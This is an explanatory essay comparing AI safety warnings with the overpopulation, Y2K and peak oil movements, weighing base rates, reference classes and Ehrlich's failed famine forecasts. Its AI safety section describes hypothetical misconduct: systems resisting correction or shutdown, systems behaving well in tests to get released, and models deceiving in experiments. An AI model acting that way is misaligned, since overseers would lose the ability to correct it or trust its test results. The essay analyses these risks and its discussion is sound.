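# AI safety compared with the overpopulation, Y2K and peak oil movements

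## Which movements are being compared, and what did each one warn of?

A secular doomsday movement organises around a forecast of large-scale disaster based on scientific or technical claims, not religious ones. Three of the best known since the 1960s concerned overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug and peak oil. Each had scientists or engineers among its founders and reached a wide public. None of the disasters happened on the scale that the most alarmed forecasters expected.

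The AI safety movement consists of the people and organisations who believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and who work to prevent it. Critics often group it with earlier predictions of catastrophe. One critic, in an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, compares "AI doomers" to a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse. Most entries on that list come from Judaism, Christianity and Islam, though, and a date worked out from scripture is a poor comparison for a claim about software. The secular warnings about overpopulation, Y2K and peak oil are closer comparisons because their supporters argued from data that other people could check.

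### Overpopulation

Thomas Malthus, a British economist and pastor, argued in 1798 that an unchecked population grows geometrically (2, 4, 8, 16) while the food supply grows only arithmetically (2, 4, 6, 8), so population must eventually outgrow food. The historian Derek Hoff writes in the encyclopedia entry *Zero Population Growth* that this fear returned after the Second World War, when better hygiene and public health cut death rates in poor countries and a baby boom enlarged the populations of rich ones. World population growth peaked at about 2.1 percent a year between 1965 and 1970.

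Paul Ehrlich was a Stanford entomologist little known outside his field when he published a quickly written paperback, *The Population Bomb*, in May 1968, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. Ehrlich (1968) wrote that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over" and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. He based his argument on how quickly the population was doubling. For most of recorded history, it had doubled about once every thousand years. The doubling to one billion, around 1850, took some 200 years, and the doubling to two billion took 80. By 1968 the doubling time was about 37 years, and in many poor countries it was between 20 and 35. A country whose population doubles in 25 years must also double its food, roads, power and doctors in that time just to maintain its standard of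 living.

Ehrlich wanted population control in the United States through incentives and penalties, "but by compulsion if voluntary methods fail", and he wanted the country to push others into similar programmes. He proposed reversing the tax code's favour to parents by adding $600 to a family's taxable income for each of the first two children and $1,200 for each further child. He also proposed luxury taxes on cribs and diapers, prizes for childless years of marriage, and a federal Department of Population and Environment with power to take "whatever steps are necessary". He discussed adding sterilants to the water supply, which he said colleagues had suggested. He rejected the idea because no suitable sterilant was available and it was politically hopeless, but he wanted research that might lead to one.

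Ehrlich asked his readers to have no more than two children each and to write to politicians, editors and advertisers. He calculated that 30,000 people writing one letter a day would send the establishment ten million a year. Ehrlich, Richard Bowers and Charles Remington founded Zero Population Growth (ZPG), now called Population Connection, in the year the book came out, according to *Population Connection's statement on Paul Ehrlich's passing* (Nater, 2026), though Hoff dates the founding to 1969. Ehrlich became its first president, and the book sold more than two million copies, as The Conversation reports.

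### Y2K

Y2K is shorthand for "year 2000". Memory was expensive in the early decades of computing, so programmers saved space by storing years as two digits, and 1965 became 65. Calculations were correct as long as both dates fell in the same century. In 1999, a program calculated the age of a person born in 1965 by subtracting 65 from 99, which gave 34. In 2000, the same program would subtract 65 from 00 and get minus 65. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* (Crockford, 2021) explains that the year 2000 would be indistinguishable from 1900.

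A program with this fault may stop, or it may treat a bank card that expires in "00" as a century out of date and refuse it. It may also keep running and produce wrong figures that nobody notices for weeks, which is harder to deal with than a crash. The larger fear was that many small failures at the same moment might add up to social and economic chaos, because banks, telephone networks and power companies relied on one another's computers.

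The Y2K warnings came mainly from people who worked with computers. Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, drew wide attention to the problem within the industry with his 1993 article "Doomsday 2000". They wanted managers to pay people to search their code and repair or replace whatever was faulty before the end of 1999, which was tedious and expensive work. Programmers could expand every year to four digits or, more cheaply, leave the dates alone and add a rule, such as reading 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029. Anyone with access to the code could see the fault, and the deadline was fixed, but people didn't know how many systems were affected or how much damage would follow.

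The Y2K bug also attracted a very different public in the late 1990s. Some survivalists stored food and ammunition. Some evangelical Christians saw the bug as a sign of the end times, and others saw a chance to win converts by feeding their neighbours. A few left-wing activists hoped the scare would revive local communities.

### Peak oil

Peak oil is the point at which world oil production reaches its maximum and begins to fall. A great deal of oil is still in the ground at the peak, so the idea differs from the older fear that oil will "run out". After the peak, companies can pump less oil each year, and an economy that depends on more oil every year has to manage on less.

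The peak oil argument began with single oilfields, whose output tends to rise, level off and decline. In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, applied the same pattern to the United States as a whole. In 1998 two oil industry veterans, Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, applied it to the world and argued that conventional oil output would probably start to fall within about ten years. Moderate supporters asked governments to start switching to other fuels and lowering consumption well before the peak, because cars, power plants and pipelines take decades to replace. Campbell also proposed an international agreement to cut oil use in step with depletion.

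The popular peak oil movement, which flourished in the United States mainly from 2005 to 2010, expected much worse than high prices. In *Peak Oil*, Schneider-Mayerson (2015) describes "peakists" who foresaw a series of economic, social and political catastrophes after oil production peaked, and who discussed them through websites, forums, conferences, videos and novels. Many of them came from the political left. Fear of the peak and of climate change turned many into survivalists, who put their energy into preparing for social breakdown.

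### AI safety

The idea behind the AI safety movement goes back at least to the 1960s, when the mathematician Irving John Good reasoned that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", with each generation building a more capable one. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would probably arrive within thirty years, and no later than 2030. As Crockford notes, most of the early writers welcomed the prospect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom focused on the danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Many academic researchers now share his concern, as do people inside the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The demands of the movement's supporters range from research on controlling such systems, to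 outside testing and legal limits, to an international halt on building them.

A machine might escape the control of the people who made it, and it would not have to be conscious or malicious to do so. The argument for this has several steps, and a reader may accept some and reject others.

The warning about AI starts with how developers make these systems. They set up a vast network of adjustable numbers, run it on huge quantities of text and tasks, and keep changing the numbers in whatever direction improves the results. The resulting model often works extremely well, but nobody wrote its rules line by line, as a programmer would for a payroll program, and nobody can yet reliably read them off the numbers. The model may therefore have learned something close to what the developers intended, with a difference that shows only in situations the training did not cover.

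The difference matters more when a system carries out long plans on its own. Such a system has a goal in the thin sense that its actions tend to bring about a certain outcome. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a superintelligent machine is given the task of making as many paperclips as possible. Its makers set no sensible limits, and it ends up turning every available resource into paperclips. Bostrom uses this deliberately silly example to show that a harmless goal can become lethal when a sufficiently powerful system pursues it without restraint.

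AI safety researchers also argue that almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power, and harder to reach once someone switches the system off. A system that plans well could therefore resist correction even if no engineer gave it an urge to survive. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. The same reasoning undermines testing, because a system that can tell a test from real use could behave well in the test in order to be released.

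The last step is that people may discover the mistake only when they no longer have the power to correct it. This could happen if the system is much more capable than the people who oversee it, or if companies and governments have handed it so many decisions that they can no longer do without it. Good's intelligence explosion could cause this quickly, but a slow handover could also cause it.

Crockford sets out the objections of François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google. Chollet argued in 2017 that intelligence always depends on a body, an environment and a culture, that general intelligence does not exist, and that each algorithm can handle only its own specific problem. The point about algorithms is now out of date, since one model can write software, translate and do mathematics. His other argument, about scientific progress, has held up better. He held that bottlenecks and diminishing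 returns keep progress roughly steady even as the effort put into it grows, so machines that improve machines need not produce an intelligence explosion. This is a serious objection to the claim about speed. It does not affect the claims about training and testing, though slower progress would give people more time to notice and repair faults.

### Can people still prevent the disaster?

Scholars of religion have several terms for movements that expect an end, including "millenarian" and "apocalyptic". Millenarian belief was originally the Christian expectation of Christ's thousand-year reign, as described in the Book of Revelation. The broader definition in CenSAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021), a reference-work entry, covers the belief that the present order will give way, often through catastrophe, to a long age of harmony. It includes secular cases such as strands of Marxism. Apocalypticism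 is a looser term. The working definition in CenSAMM's *Apocalypticism* (2021) requires only a belief in the impending or possible destruction of the world or of the existing social order.

All four movements are apocalyptic in this loose sense, but the word "millenarian" fits them less well. A programmer who repaired dates in a bank's software was trying to keep the bank working after 1 January 2000 and expected no golden age. The word fits much better for the survivalists who hoped that Y2K would sweep away a corrupt technological society. AI safety is harder to classify, because many people who fear advanced AI also expect enormous benefits if it goes well. Crockford applies the term "technological millenarianism" to both hopes and fears of this kind.

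The label does not show whether a forecast is right. James Hughes, in *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, argues that millennial habits of thought can lead people to underestimate catastrophic risks as well as overestimate them, and can make people fatalistic. He sees knowing about these habits as a way to separate a grounded estimate of a risk from the psychological baggage around it.

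The folklorist Daniel Wojcik draws a more useful distinction in *Avertive Apocalypticism* (2011), between beliefs about an end that nothing can stop and beliefs about an end that is near but preventable by human action. He calls the first kind unconditional apocalypticism and the second avertive apocalypticism. Many evangelical Christians hold a form of the first known as premillennial dispensationalism, in which the end follows God's timetable and some believers regard attempts to prevent it as heresy. Most of Wojcik's examples of the second are religious. For example, followers of a Catholic visionary in Queens, New York, expected a comet and a third world war to kill three quarters of humanity unless enough people prayed and repented. But he also names secular warnings meant to move people to act, including *The Population Bomb*.

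Ehrlich's book fits the avertive category only in part. He said that no crash programme would prevent the famines he forecast for the 1970s, so nobody can defend that forecast by saying that his warning prevented them. He thought population control could still prevent a later stage, in which "mankind will breed itself into oblivion", but he called the chance that anyone would start his complete programme "probably infinitesimal".

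The Y2K repair effort was entirely avertive, since the only reason to publicise the bug was to get it fixed. The movement still had a fatalist wing. Gary North, a Christian writer with a large website on the subject, maintained that nobody could fix the problem in time and that it would destroy national governments, a result he looked forward to. Peak oil theorists all treated an eventual decline as unavoidable, because oil is finite, but disagreed about whether societies could soften the consequences. A large part of the American following thought they could not.

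AI safety is avertive in an unusually direct way, because the danger would come from something that people are building and could choose not to build. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic figures in the movement, put their warning as a conditional in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. There is fatalism in AI safety too. Yudkowsky argued in a 2022 essay that humanity was very unlikely to survive and should at least aim to die "with dignity", by which he meant continuing to improve the odds.

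Avertive warnings are harder to test than unconditional ones because believers can take credit when the disaster doesn't arrive. Wojcik describes the Aetherius Society, a religious group that believes in contact with extraterrestrials, whose members say their prayers ended the Cold War and stopped an earthquake that would have dropped California into the Pacific. A programmer who says that repairs kept a payroll system working in January 2000 is making the same kind of claim, but can show others that the old code fails when the clock is set forward.

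### Moderates and extremists

People within each movement agreed on the danger but on little else. Hoff writes that most supporters of zero population growth wanted education and voluntary limits on family size, while a small and vocal minority called for the forced sterilisation of women after a certain number of births. Ehrlich stood somewhere between them, proposing tax measures and holding compulsion in reserve. His own organisation has since moved away from that position; Nater (2026), in *Reflecting on Paul Ehrlich's legacy*, calls his book "certainly problematic" for suggesting that coercion might be necessary. In the peak oil movement, some geologists expected a hard decade of high prices, while other people expected the end of industrial society. The AI safety movement includes both researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at a few percent and want better testing, and people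 who think extinction is nearly certain and want a worldwide ban.

This makes it easy for a critic to bias the comparison by setting the whole AI safety movement beside Gary North, or for a defender to do so by setting the most careful AI researcher beside a peak oil believer who stockpiles food. A fair comparison sets the technical case for AI risk beside Campbell's case on peak oil or de Jager's on Y2K, and the fatalists of one movement beside those of another.

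### The four features to compare

Four features bear on whether a warning deserves belief.

Each forecast starts from a trend, its driver: population growth, unrepaired code, oil depletion or AI capability. Each also has a link to harm, the claim that the driver will cause the predicted disaster. This link can fail even when the forecast is right about the driver. Ehrlich was right that world population would keep growing after 1968, but wrong that the growth would lead to mass starvation. Critics who point to past failures therefore need to say which part failed, and whether the case for AI risk depends on a similar part. It also matters whether the forecaster gave a date, because anyone can check a dated forecast once the date has passed, while people can go on defending an undated one indefinitely.

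The role of insiders is harder to assess. Insiders are people whose knowledge comes from working in the industry or field that a warning is about, such as petroleum geologists on oil reserves or programmers on old code. They may know things that outsiders cannot, but they may also have something to sell. A consultant who charges for Y2K repairs, for example, has a reason to find the bug alarming. Insiders' testimony therefore counts most when they stand to lose by giving it.

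Absorption is the process by which a movement's people, ideas or demands become part of governments or companies. An institution with its own experts has presumably examined a warning before spending heavily in response, so the spending is some evidence for the warning. The evidence is weak because institutions also follow fashion, votes and legal advice. Absorption matters more for interpreting the outcome. A warning was probably wrong if nobody acted on it and nothing happened, but the same outcome is much harder to interpret if thousands of organisations acted.

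Finally, the movements differ in the evidence that outsiders could see before the predicted date. A Y2K sceptic in 1998 could set a computer's clock forward and watch what it did. Anyone who doubted Ehrlich could follow grain harvests and death rates from year to year, and anyone who doubted Campbell could follow oil production. For AI, the nearest equivalent is how present systems behave in tests, but the two sides disagree about what would count as evidence. When a model deceives in an experiment, people who fear loss of control see an early sign of the danger, while many sceptics see an ordinary fault that engineers will find and repair.

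## Do past false alarms count against warnings about AI?

Critics of the AI safety movement often start by listing predicted disasters that never came. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls the fear of AI "the latest in a series of panics". He writes that The New Republic announced an age of famine in 1964, and an age of obesity followed. His other examples include peak oil and the belief among writers in the early 1970s that the Earth could not support four billion people, when it now supports eight billion. Lewis regards the AI warnings as plainly false, so he mostly discusses why people give them. He blames the memory of nuclear war, a loss of faith in democratic government and an internet that rewards frightening stories.

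Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Ehrlich with Yudkowsky. Ehrlich said that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come". Yudkowsky said children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Both men mix with academics and call themselves rational, but Pessimists Archive considers them too invested in their positions to question them. At 90, Ehrlich still believed he had got only the dates wrong. Pessimists Archive asks by what date Yudkowsky would admit a mistake, and predicts that he never will.

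The request for a date is fair. The rest of the comparison is weaker, because a warning about AI can be right even if it sounds like a mistaken warning about harvests. But defenders of the AI warnings should take seriously the article's point that a false alarm can do a great deal of harm if governments believe it. The article blames Ehrlich's ideas for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China.

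### From "possible" to "soon"

In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about society and industry, describes a cycle that begins when intellectuals identify something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. He says they are usually right, given their assumptions. Enough global warming would kill everyone, for example, and so would enough radioactive cobalt spread over the whole Earth.

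Some of these intellectuals then describe how the disaster could happen within a decade or two. They rely on much weaker assumptions to do this, though the careful ones say they are only offering a model or a scenario. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the story without the caveats. When the disaster hasn't happened after twenty or thirty years, the public loses interest, seldom because anyone has refuted the argument. Landau-Taylor objects that people go from "this could happen" to "this will happen soon" without good evidence about the timing.

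He finds the first popular case just after the First World War. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Bombers did wreck cities in the Second World War, but the war killed about seven percent of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century. After 1945 people feared that fallout would poison the whole planet. In the 1980s they feared a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. People have also feared catastrophe from overpopulation, exhausted minerals, pollution and global warming.

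Landau-Taylor places AI at the end of this series. Novelists and philosophers imagined machines replacing humanity long before Yudkowsky did. Landau-Taylor says Yudkowsky and his allies added the claim that such machines are close, and thinks they support it with little more than a shared feeling and many graphs.

In *The Doom Franchise* (2026), the computer scientist Ben Recht also distrusts the graphs. He traces a line from Ehrlich's rough calculations through *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book based on a computer simulation of the world economy, to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. In his view, simulation makes a guess look objective. He also calls the AI scenarios "design documents, not forecasts", because they draw on what engineers and executives say they want to build. This second criticism weakens the comparison with Ehrlich, because nobody in 1968 was trying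 to cause a famine. If rich companies are spending trillions of dollars to build what people fear, AI progress is more likely to continue, although that doesn't prove it will cause harm.

### What the lists leave out

Past false alarms show that some warnings are wrong, but to draw a conclusion about AI from them, a critic needs to know how often warnings are wrong. A list of only failed warnings cannot show this, because it could be long whether nine warnings in ten fail or one in ten.

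Examples of ignored warnings are just as easy to find. People worried too little about tobacco and lead in petrol, and both did enormous harm. The European Environment Agency's two-volume *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* mostly covers dangers that somebody pointed out and nobody acted on. A collection with that title was likely to contain many such cases, so it doesn't show how often warnings prove right either.

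Supporters of the AI safety movement sometimes make the same mistake in reverse. They point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power in 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within about a day. The story shows that an eminent expert can be wrong to call something impossible, but experts have also been right to say so about perpetual motion, so it doesn't make superintelligent machines any more likely.

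Some of the alarms that critics laugh at were partly right, so it is inaccurate to count them as plain failures. Textile workers said that machines would take their jobs, and the machines did. Kings feared that people would plot against them in coffee houses, and people did. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates worries that writing will weaken memory, and few people now learn long poems by heart. In each case the warning was right about an effect but wrong, or at least one-sided, about whether the effect would leave people worse off.

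The critics' own lists have similar problems. Lewis includes a pundit's 2019 warning that a coming pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people. A pandemic began within months and, by the count he uses, killed seven million. The prediction was exaggerated, but it is a poor example of a catastrophe that never occurred. Lewis also accepts that nuclear war once threatened humanity's existence, so he must accept that decades without a disaster don't prove the warning false. Landau-Taylor writes that rich countries forced industry to clean up in the 1970s, so pollution, like Y2K, is a doubtful example of a failed warning.

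### Has anyone counted both kinds?

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University made a fairer count than most of how often warnings prove right. According to Resources' review of his book *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he examined 31 public controversies over health risks between 1948 and 1971. He could not pick cases to suit a conclusion, because an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had already chosen them for a book published in 1977. Of the 31 warnings, 18 proved sound and 13 did not.

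Mazur also looked for clues that a reader could have used at the time. Warnings from normal research at a recognised scientific institution were sound more often than those from government officials or campaigners. Warnings that appeared alone were also sound more often than those that appeared amid other health scares. The amount of publicity made no difference. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book that turned the American public against the pesticide DDT, would have looked doubtful on both useful clues, because Carson wrote as a journalist for readers already alarmed about other chemicals. The clues are no easier to apply to AI, because warnings come from both university researchers and campaigners, at a time when people have many other worries.

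For *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases that other writers had described as needless regulation of a harmless thing. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the risk did not exist. Four cases met these criteria, including the American swine flu programme of 1976. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population after twelve soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey and one died. Some 40 million people received the vaccine, but the expected epidemic did not occur.

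About a third of the 88 supposed false alarms were real risks. Acid rain, for example, had damaged mountain forests of spruce and fir in the eastern United States. For another third, the science remained unsettled. This is good evidence that people who compile lists of false alarms do not check them very carefully.

Hansen and Tickner's count is poor evidence that false alarms are rare, because it left out every alarm that regulators ignored. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, for instance, is not among its false positives. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier publication of the same count for calling many uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, it treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as the true values. Much of the disagreement is over whether to treat a risk as real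 until someone disproves it or as imaginary until someone proves it. The second standard produces far more false alarms.

Mazur's count refutes Lewis's claim that such panics always prove wrong, if that claim covers warnings in general. But neither count includes a threat to all of humanity, so a critic can reasonably answer that warnings about a sweetener or a pesticide belong in a different category.

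### Which past cases is AI like?

That answer is a claim about the reference class, the set of past cases against which people judge a new one. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain the idea with car insurance. An insurer cannot know whether a particular driver will crash next year, but it can find out what share of drivers in the same city crashed in past years. If five in a hundred crashed each year, the insurer can reasonably start from a probability of five percent and adjust it for the driver's age or type of car.

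Any event belongs to many classes. A young driver with a family car is both a young driver and a family-car owner, and the two groups crash at different rates. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) recounts how the philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this difficulty in 1949. On its account, people construct probabilities with models, so getting different probabilities from different classes is not a real problem. Anyone who wants to use one of those probabilities still has to defend their choice of class.

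The starting probability that warnings about AI are right depends almost entirely on which past cases they are compared with. A critic who compares them with doomsday movements starts near zero, because no such movement's predicted doomsday has happened. Someone who compares AI with other new technologies finds that many have killed people but none has wiped out humanity. Someone who treats the warnings as the findings of a field's own experts could cite Mazur and start above one half, at least for the claim that some real danger exists.

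In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) used several reference classes to estimate starting probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2070, which ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Known threats such as asteroids, supernovae and biological weapons gave at most 0.056 percent over fifty years. Earlier inventions that had seemed threatening gave between 0.6 and 6 percent, but those figures depend heavily on the initial assumptions because none of the inventions has wiped out humanity. The highest figures came from what happened to animals after a more capable species arrived. The share of species that died out ranged from zero to 67 percent depending on the measure, with a weighted average of 6.7 percent.

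Opponents of this method call it "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering the other's reference class with one of its own. Freitas-Groff accepts some of this criticism, but replies that good forecasters start from base rates and then adjust, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject all of these reference classes. In their view, extinction caused by AI is so unlike anything in the past that nobody can use vanished animals or the industrial revolution to estimate how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligent machine. They conclude that governments should not base policy on such probabilities. If they are right, critics can't use past false alarms as evidence against warnings about AI either, because the famines Ehrlich predicted are no more like a loss of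 control over software than the extinction of the mammoth is.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) accepts rough numbers more readily. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had no large statistical trials to draw on. Officials often have to use imprecise and contested expert estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice.

### An illustrative calculation

A small example illustrates how much the answer depends on the reference class. Neither of its two answers is an estimate of the risk from AI.

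Suppose a reader puts AI with the popular fears in Landau-Taylor's history: modern war after 1918, worldwide fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution and global warming. That makes seven cases, and civilisation survived all of them. Zero out of seven would make the next case impossible, which is more than seven cases can prove. A common remedy is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count:

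starting probability = (cases that came true + 1) ÷ (all cases + 2)

For the seven fears, this gives 1 ÷ 9, or about 11 percent. Grouping AI with Mazur's health warnings instead gives 19 ÷ 33, or about 58 percent.

Part of the gap arises because the two count different things. Landau-Taylor's cases come true only if civilisation falls, whereas Mazur counted a warning as sound if the danger to health was real. The 11 percent also depends heavily on which scares are included, so it can change without any new information about AI. Landau-Taylor mentions five more scares that never caught on with the public, including self-copying nanomachines and accidents in particle accelerators. Adding them lowers the figure to 7 percent. Adding 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse to the original seven fears, like those in the Wikipedia list one critic used, lowers it to about half a percent.

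Evidence about AI can then change the estimate a lot. A test result that is five times as likely if the warning is right as if it is wrong would raise one reader's estimate from 11 percent (odds of 1 to 8) to 38 percent (odds of 5 to 8), and another's from 58 percent to 87 percent. If the result were a hundred times as likely, the two estimates would rise to 93 and 99 percent, and the disagreement over reference classes would hardly matter. Results that pointed the other way would lower both estimates in the same way.

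### Why nobody can look back on an extinction

Human extinction can never appear among past cases, because nobody would be left to record it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that estimates based on past frequencies therefore systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that leave no observers. If so, a long run of failed extinction predictions is weak evidence against a new warning, since survivors would see such a run however dangerous the world had been.

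Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disagrees, using the example of a woman whose fishing net has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. Ordinarily, her catch is no evidence about small fish, which would have slipped through. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish. Similarly, people could not have observed their own extinction, but their survival is evidence that extinction is not very likely. Thomas grants that, among worlds that survive, the true rate of dangerous events tends to be higher than the observed rate. He calculates that this effect and the evidence from survival cancel out, so the past remains a reasonable guide.

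Thomas has the stronger argument, but past survival rules out less than one might hope. If nuclear war would kill everyone and had a 10 percent chance of happening each year, humanity would have had about a 1 in 4,600 chance of surviving the eighty years since 1945. At 1 percent a year, the chance would have been 45 percent. Surviving those years is therefore strong evidence against the higher figure but almost none against the lower one, even though 1 percent a year would be an appalling risk. The past offers even less evidence about AI, since for almost all of it no machine could plausibly have escaped human control.

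Defenders of the AI warnings cannot use this point to excuse the older failed predictions. Ehrlich predicted famines that would kill hundreds of millions of people, but billions would have survived to see them. Peak oil believers expected industrial society to collapse, and survivors would have seen that too.

### What can critics fairly ask for?

Ehrlich was a university scientist, the population growth he warned about was real, and his figures for the doubling time were correct, but he was still wrong about the famines. A real trend and a scientist's backing are therefore not enough to establish a warning. Past failures like this support Landau-Taylor's demand for an argument that covers every step. For AI, such an argument would have to support each step from training a model to a permanent loss of human control, and include a rough estimate of when systems that capable will arrive. Landau-Taylor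 also accepts that the destructive power of technology grows over time and that each prediction deserves its own technical evaluation. Ehrlich's mistakes cannot settle whether anyone has justified the timing for AI, which depends on the forecasts themselves.

Critics also need a complete argument. Ehrlich thought that food production could not keep up with population, and farmers proved him wrong. A critic who cites his failure against the AI safety movement could argue that engineers will likewise learn to control AI systems as quickly as they make them more capable. People can look for evidence about that claim, whereas "they said the same about overpopulation" gives them no specific claim about AI to check.

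An incomplete argument can still justify some precautions. If losing a flock is a hundred times as bad as a wasted run up the hill, villagers should run even when only one cry of "wolf" in fifty is real. This works because a wasted run takes little effort. Stopping AI development would mean giving up much more, and Pessimists Archive argues that it would lead to the deaths of people whom new drugs could have saved. Calling for a worldwide ban therefore requires a much stronger case than calling for better testing of AI systems.

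## How were the earlier forecasts built, and how did they turn out?

The earlier forecasters usually started from sound measurements of births, barrels of oil or computer code. To predict a disaster, they also had to assume how quickly others would grow food, find oil or repair software. Their predictions depended mostly on those assumptions, several of which were badly wrong.

### A formula for doomsday

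In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. DeGeurin (2026) wrote about the prediction a month before that date in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

A population that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double. Von Foerster's group noticed that the human population had been doubling faster and faster, and found a formula that fitted estimates for the previous two thousand years:

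population ≈ 179 billion ÷ (years left until November 2026)

The published version raises the number of years left to the power 0.99, which changes the result little. For 1960, with 67 years left, the formula gives 2.7 billion people, close to the actual 3 billion. As the years left shrink towards zero, the predicted population grows without limit. The three scientists knew this was absurd, and used it to argue for controlling population growth.

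For 2016 the formula gives about 16 billion people, more than twice the actual number. Population growth had begun to slow around 1970, and about 8.3 billion people were alive on the forecast date. The formula had fit two thousand years of data well, but that didn't make its forecast reliable, because it included nothing about why people have children.

### Ehrlich's famines

Ehrlich was wrong about food but much more accurate about population. If world population had doubled in 37 years, as he projected, it would have grown from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to 7 billion in 2005. The actual number in 2005 was about 6.5 billion.

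Paul Ehrlich gave dates for his famine predictions from the start. In a 1967 New Scientist article, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026), he wrote, "Sometime between 1970 and 1985, the world will undergo vast famines." The following year, *The Population Bomb* put the famines in the 1970s and said that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine). By the 1971 revised edition, Ehrlich had extended the period to include the 1980s.

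The first edition included three scenarios, which *Earth Read-Out* (1969), a review in the underground newspaper Fifth Estate, quotes at length. The worst ends in nuclear war in 1980. In the most hopeful, which Ehrlich found the most appealing, the United States stops sending food to India and Egypt in 1974, famine spreads through Asia, Africa and South America, and perhaps half a billion people starve before the "major die-back" ends in about 1985. Governments then aim for a world population of two billion by 2025. Ehrlich meant the scenarios as illustrations, so it would be unfair to judge them as predictions, but they do show the scale of disaster he had in mind.

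Other writers agreed with him, including William and Paul Paddock. In their 1967 book *Famine 1975!*, they expected that from 1975 the United States would no longer have enough spare grain for the hungry countries. They proposed sorting those countries as medics sort the wounded. According to the World Socialist Movement's review of the book, *Threat of Famine*, they would have abandoned India, Egypt and Haiti as hopeless.

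According to EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published*, Ehrlich made his forecasts by extending current trends, assuming that people would keep behaving as they did. His forecast of famine required two trends, because food per person falls only if population grows faster than the food supply. He had a good figure for population growth but little more than a guess for growth in the food supply.

The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, later estimated the food available per person, in kilocalories a day. The regional figures below come from the same series, as reproduced in GreenFacts' *Global and regional per capita food consumption*.

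| Region | 1964–66 | 1974–76 | 1984–86 | 1997–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2,358 | 2,435 | 2,655 | 2,803 |
| South Asia | 2,017 | 1,986 | 2,205 | 2,403 |
| East Asia | 1,957 | 2,105 | 2,559 | 2,921 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa (without South Africa) | 2,058 | 2,079 | 2,057 | 2,195 |

World population grew by nearly 80 percent over those 33 years, or 1.8 percent a year, while the total food supply more than doubled, growing by roughly 2.3 percent a year. If the two rates had been reversed, food per person would have fallen by about 15 percent, and people in many poor countries would have gone hungry. In South Asia, the region Ehrlich and the Paddocks worried about most, food supply per person fell slightly by the mid-1970s before recovering. Anyone reading the Indian figures in 1975 could have thought the forecast was coming true.

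The agency's *Food balance sheets 2010–2023*, which use a newer method, put the world figure at 3,016 kilocalories in 2023, the first year above 3,000. Africa's supply has barely changed since 2010 and was 2,556 kilocalories in 2023.

Deaths from famine fell steeply over the same period. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* counts about 130 million deaths between 1870 and 1970, some 30 million of them in China between 1959 and 1961. It counts fewer than 9 million from 1970 to 2022. Ehrlich forecast "hundreds of millions" in a single decade, and even 200 million would be more than twenty times the count for that whole half-century. He also said the world death rate must rise substantially, but it fell by more than a third.

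These counts are rough and leave out famines that killed fewer than 100,000 people. The high and low estimates for some of the worst recent famines, in North Korea and the Democratic Republic of Congo, differ by several million deaths, according to Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013). Errors of that size are far too small to make the forecast correct. The World Peace Foundation warns that famine deaths have been rising again, with a famine under way in Sudan.

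Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who had worked on the book with him, gave a different count in 2009, when they estimated that perhaps 300 million people had died of hunger and related diseases since 1968. Their figure includes people weakened by years of poor diet who then died of an infection, and it reflects an enormous harm. But such deaths were already common in 1968, whereas the book had forecast famines on a scale the world had never seen.

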